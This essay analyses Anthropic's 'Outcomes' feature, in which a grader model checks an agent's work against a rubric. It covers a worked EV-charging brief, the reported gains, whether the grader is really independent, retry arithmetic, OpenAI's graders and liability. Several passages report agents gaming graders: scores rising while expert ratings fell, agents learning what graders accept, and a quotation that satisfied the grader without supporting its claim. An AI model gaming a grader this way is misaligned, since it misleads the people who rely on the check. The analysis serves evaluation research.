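In *Outcomes*, a guide for Anthropic's customers, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) had an agent write a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. The rubric listed seven topics and required the grader to open every cited web page and look for the quoted words.

They warn that a grader tends to approve everything by default. If the rubric only requires the brief to cover demand charges (fees based on peak power use), the grader can skim the brief, find a paragraph on the subject and pass it. Their rubric required a figure in dollars per kilowatt or a share of operating costs, so the grader had something definite to look for. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar tendency in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, which marked the overwhelming majority of steps as correct when checking solutions to difficult maths problems.

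The first draft covered five of the seven topics. It had no figure for demand charges, and it took its figure for the losses of EVgo, a charging company, from a news article, although the rubric required an official financial report. The second draft cited a press release that EVgo had filed with the US financial regulator. The grader rejected it because it wasn't an annual or quarterly report. The third draft cited the annual report and passed, about 13 minutes after the job began.

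But the brief that passed seems to break the rubric in two places. The rubric required EVgo's most recent annual or quarterly report. The brief used the annual report for 2024, though the run took place in May 2026, when a listed American company would normally have filed several newer reports. The rubric also required each quotation to support its claim, but the quotation given for EVgo's $126.7 million loss is only a table heading and doesn't include the loss. The grader was strict about the type of document but apparently missed both problems.

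### What the performance figures leave out

Anthropic says Outcomes improved success rates by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, and that the hardest problems benefited most. It also reports improvements of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint presentations on its internal benchmarks. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* had credited the same "up to 10 points" to Managed Agents as a whole, in tests of structured file generation. Both "up to 10 points" figures may well come from the same tests.

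Neither announcement gives the number of tasks, the model, the number of rounds allowed or the method for judging success. The number of rounds matters because an agent with three attempts should beat one with a single attempt even if the feedback is useless. If a similar grader judged which files were successful, some of the gain could also come from agents learning what such graders accept. The size of the improvement is unclear too. Starting from a success rate of 60%, an 8.4% improvement could mean 68.4% if it is in percentage points, or about 65% if it is relative.

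### How independent the grader is

Nowicki and Bhat call the grader independent, and it is independent of the agent's conversation, but they also say it has "the same model and tools as the writer".

The grader starts with a fresh context, so the agent's reasoning doesn't influence it. An agent that fails to find an annual report may conclude that a press release is just as good, and a grader that read this argument might accept it. An agent may also misremember a quotation that a new grader will look up. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) provides some older evidence that this separation helps. GPT-3.5 revised essays using feedback from a model grader, whose scores could rise while experts' ratings stalled or fell. The problem was smaller when the writer and grader saw different contexts. The separation is still incomplete because the grader reads any argument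 or self-praise that the agent puts in the document.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) measured the effect more directly, using 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each piece either in the session that had produced it or in a fresh one. On a combined measure of errors found and false alarms avoided, reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, single reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, and second reviews in the original session scored 21.7%. Only the gap between fresh-session reviews and second reviews was statistically significant. Fresh-session reviews found only 27% of the errors. The reviewers had no detailed rubric, so an Outcomes grader might do better.

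A fresh context doesn't remove what the model learned in training. If Claude wrongly believes that some accounting treatment is standard, the agent will use it and a new copy of Claude will probably accept it. Song's experiment provides little evidence about this, because the errors were planted and the reviewer had no particular reason to share them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested it using models' own wrong answers to questions about medical images. Six models judged their own and each other's wrong answers in a fresh context, without knowing which model had written them. They were still more likely to accept their own, even after the analysis adjusted for lenient graders and errors that were hard for every model to spot.

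In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems with known answers and found the same pattern. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers by a different model family. Better problem-solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. The gains from self-checking may be small because newer models already check themselves while they work, as Qwen3 did in 96% of its answers, which leaves less for a second check to find.

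A grader that uses the same model as the agent can still be useful. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that the grader has a narrower task and can look up evidence for one particular claim. The agent that wrote the charging brief had the same web tools as its grader, but the grader only had to use them to check the brief. The two still share a blind spot when the rubric doesn't call for checking a claim and the model doesn't check it unprompted.

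Using a different model as the grader isn't automatically better. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) notes that a weak grader can miss a strong agent's errors because they are subtle, even if the two models have nothing in common. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a later experiment on the same planted errors, in which one fresh review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of them, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer. Song also warns that the records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output to check them against.

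Nowicki and Bhat describe the rubric as "the only lever" customers have on the grader. A customer who wants another company's model to check the work would have to arrange that separately, after the pass.

### What happens when the agent keeps trying

Suppose 30% of an agent's drafts are good, and the grader passes 90% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 first drafts, it passes 27 good ones and 7 bad ones and rejects the other 66. Now let the agent try again after each rejection, and assume that the attempts are independent, so every new draft has the same chances whatever happened before. The probability that a job ends with bad work marked as passed, within n drafts, is

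0.07 · (1 + 0.66 + 0.66² + … + 0.66ⁿ⁻¹) = 0.07 · (1 − 0.66ⁿ) / 0.34

| Drafts allowed | Good work passed | Bad work passed | Nothing passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% | 7.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 56.6% | 14.7% | 28.7% |
| 20 | 79.4% | 20.6% | 0.0% |

In this example, bad work passes in about 7% of jobs with one attempt, 15% with three and 21% with twenty. The rate rises because extra attempts produce passes in jobs that would otherwise have ended without one, and about 21% of passed work is bad however many attempts the agent gets. Lu and colleagues point out that with endless retries, the accuracy of accepted work approaches the grader's precision, the share of passed work that is good. Here the precision is 79%, much better than the agent's own accuracy of 30%, but more retries won't raise it.

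Whether another draft is worth making depends on how much harm a bad pass does. Each new draft has a 27% chance of a good pass and a 7% chance of a bad one. If a good pass is worth 1 and no pass is worth 0, another draft is worthwhile as long as the harm from a bad pass is less than 27/7, or about 3.9. Under the independence assumption, this threshold is the same for every draft.

The assumption fails when some jobs are harder than others. Suppose 60% of the agent's drafts are good on half of the jobs, and none are good on the other half. Overall, 30% of drafts are still good, and with one attempt bad work passes in 7% of jobs. With three attempts it passes in 17%, and with twenty in 47%. On the jobs the agent can't do, it keeps submitting bad drafts until the grader passes one by mistake, which happens within twenty attempts 88% of the time.

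Two studies found this pattern in practice. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked maths solutions that had passed an automatic check, and the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts a problem had needed. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan had models retry programming tasks until their code passed a limited set of tests, then ran a more thorough set. Once they included a penalty for false passes, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for extra attempts. When the penalty for a false pass was larger than the benefit of a correct answer, the best number for some weak models was zero.

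Dependence between attempts can also limit the number of false passes. If an agent keeps resubmitting nearly the same bad draft and the grader rejects it every time, the extra attempts add none.

These calculations leave out the grader's feedback, which is the main reason to expect Outcomes to beat blind retrying. If the comments raise the share of good drafts from 30% to 60% after the first rejection, then with three attempts, good work passes in 78% of jobs and bad work in 11%. But the agent can also learn from the comments how to satisfy the grader. If the share of good drafts stays at 30% and the grader's pass rate for bad ones rises from 10% to 30%, bad work passes in 28% of jobs. The table heading quoted for EVgo's loss may be a mild case of this. It came from the kind of document the grader had required but didn't contain the number.

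Feedback also can't fix work that the grader has already passed. Even if every rejection led to a perfect revision, the 7% of jobs where a bad first draft passed would stay bad. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* conjectures that correction loops generally leave such a minimum error rate, and that it is higher when the writer and the grader tend to make the same mistakes.

### OpenAI's graders, and training instead of retrying

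OpenAI has offered graders that customers build themselves. According to OpenAI's *Graders*, a grader can check for an exact match, measure how similar two texts are, run a Python program, or give another model instructions for scoring. Scores usually run from 0 to 1, and customers can combine several graders. In an example from OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security policy. Half of the score depends on choosing the right label, such as "yes" or "needs review", and the other half is GPT-4o's score for the explanation. An answer with the right label and an explanation scored at 0.5 gets 0.75.

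Customers can use these scores to test a model or to train it to give high-scoring answers more often. Only training changes the model. With Outcomes, the agent reads the grader's comments and writes another draft, but the model behind it stays the same.

A grader's mistakes are easier to correct in Outcomes than in training, because a better rubric can prevent the same wrong pass in the next job, while correcting a training grader doesn't undo what the model has already learned from it. The score in Outcomes also has to show clearly when the loop should stop, whereas OpenAI recommends gradual scores for training, so that the model gets credit for small improvements.

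Anthropic announced Outcomes together with "dreaming", a process that reviews an agent's past sessions and saves useful patterns to its memory. If those patterns include what graders tend to accept, the agent could carry a grader's bias from one job to the next without any training.

OpenAI warns customers about "grader hacking" and suggests comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts. It is now withdrawing most of these tools. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its testing service and recommends Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, as the replacement. Promptfoo says that its team is joining OpenAI but that the tool will continue to support other companies' models. New customers can no longer train models, and existing ones lose the option on 6 January 2027. Training on a grader may have ended sooner, because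 it worked only with o4-mini, which OpenAI planned to shut down on 23 October 2026. Microsoft (2026) was also offering this kind of training for o4-mini in April, with GPT-4.1 models as graders.

### Who answers for a bad pass

Suppose an investment firm uses Outcomes to value a company, the grader returns "satisfied", and a client loses money because the valuation was wrong. The firm wrote the rubric, Anthropic supplied the agent and grader, and both treated the pass as a sign that the work was done. The firm's legal position depends on its contracts and local law, but it helps to ask who could have prevented the mistake.

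If the rubric had no criterion for the mistake, the firm was in the best position to prevent it. The grader did what the firm had specified, and such gaps are common in rubrics. If the rubric clearly covered the mistake and the grader missed it, more of the responsibility belongs to Anthropic, which supplied the grader, although the firm chose the model that the grader and agent share. The firm gets an explanation of the verdict but can't see the grader's reasoning, so finding out why the check failed may be hard.

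Many cases will fall between these two. The charging brief's rubric clearly required the most recent report, and the grader accepted an older one. A customer could reasonably blame the grader. Anthropic could reply that it advises customers in its guide to make the grader produce evidence, and that this rubric didn't require the grader to state the report's date or look for a newer one. The advice is good, but it makes the customer responsible for anticipating the grader's mistakes as well as the agent's.

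The client never saw the rubric and had no say in whether a person would review the valuation. The firm made that decision, so it should probably be responsible to the client first, regardless of what it can later recover from Anthropic. The performance figures don't include how often the grader passes bad work on different kinds of task. Anthropic could publish those rates to make it easier to decide when a person should review the work.

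Until then, customers can estimate the rate by having a person check a random sample of passed work. If 21% of passes are bad, as in the example above, a sample of ten has about a 90% chance of including at least one bad piece. A firm that finds one knows that a pass isn't enough for work of that kind, and relying on the grader alone would then be much harder to excuse.
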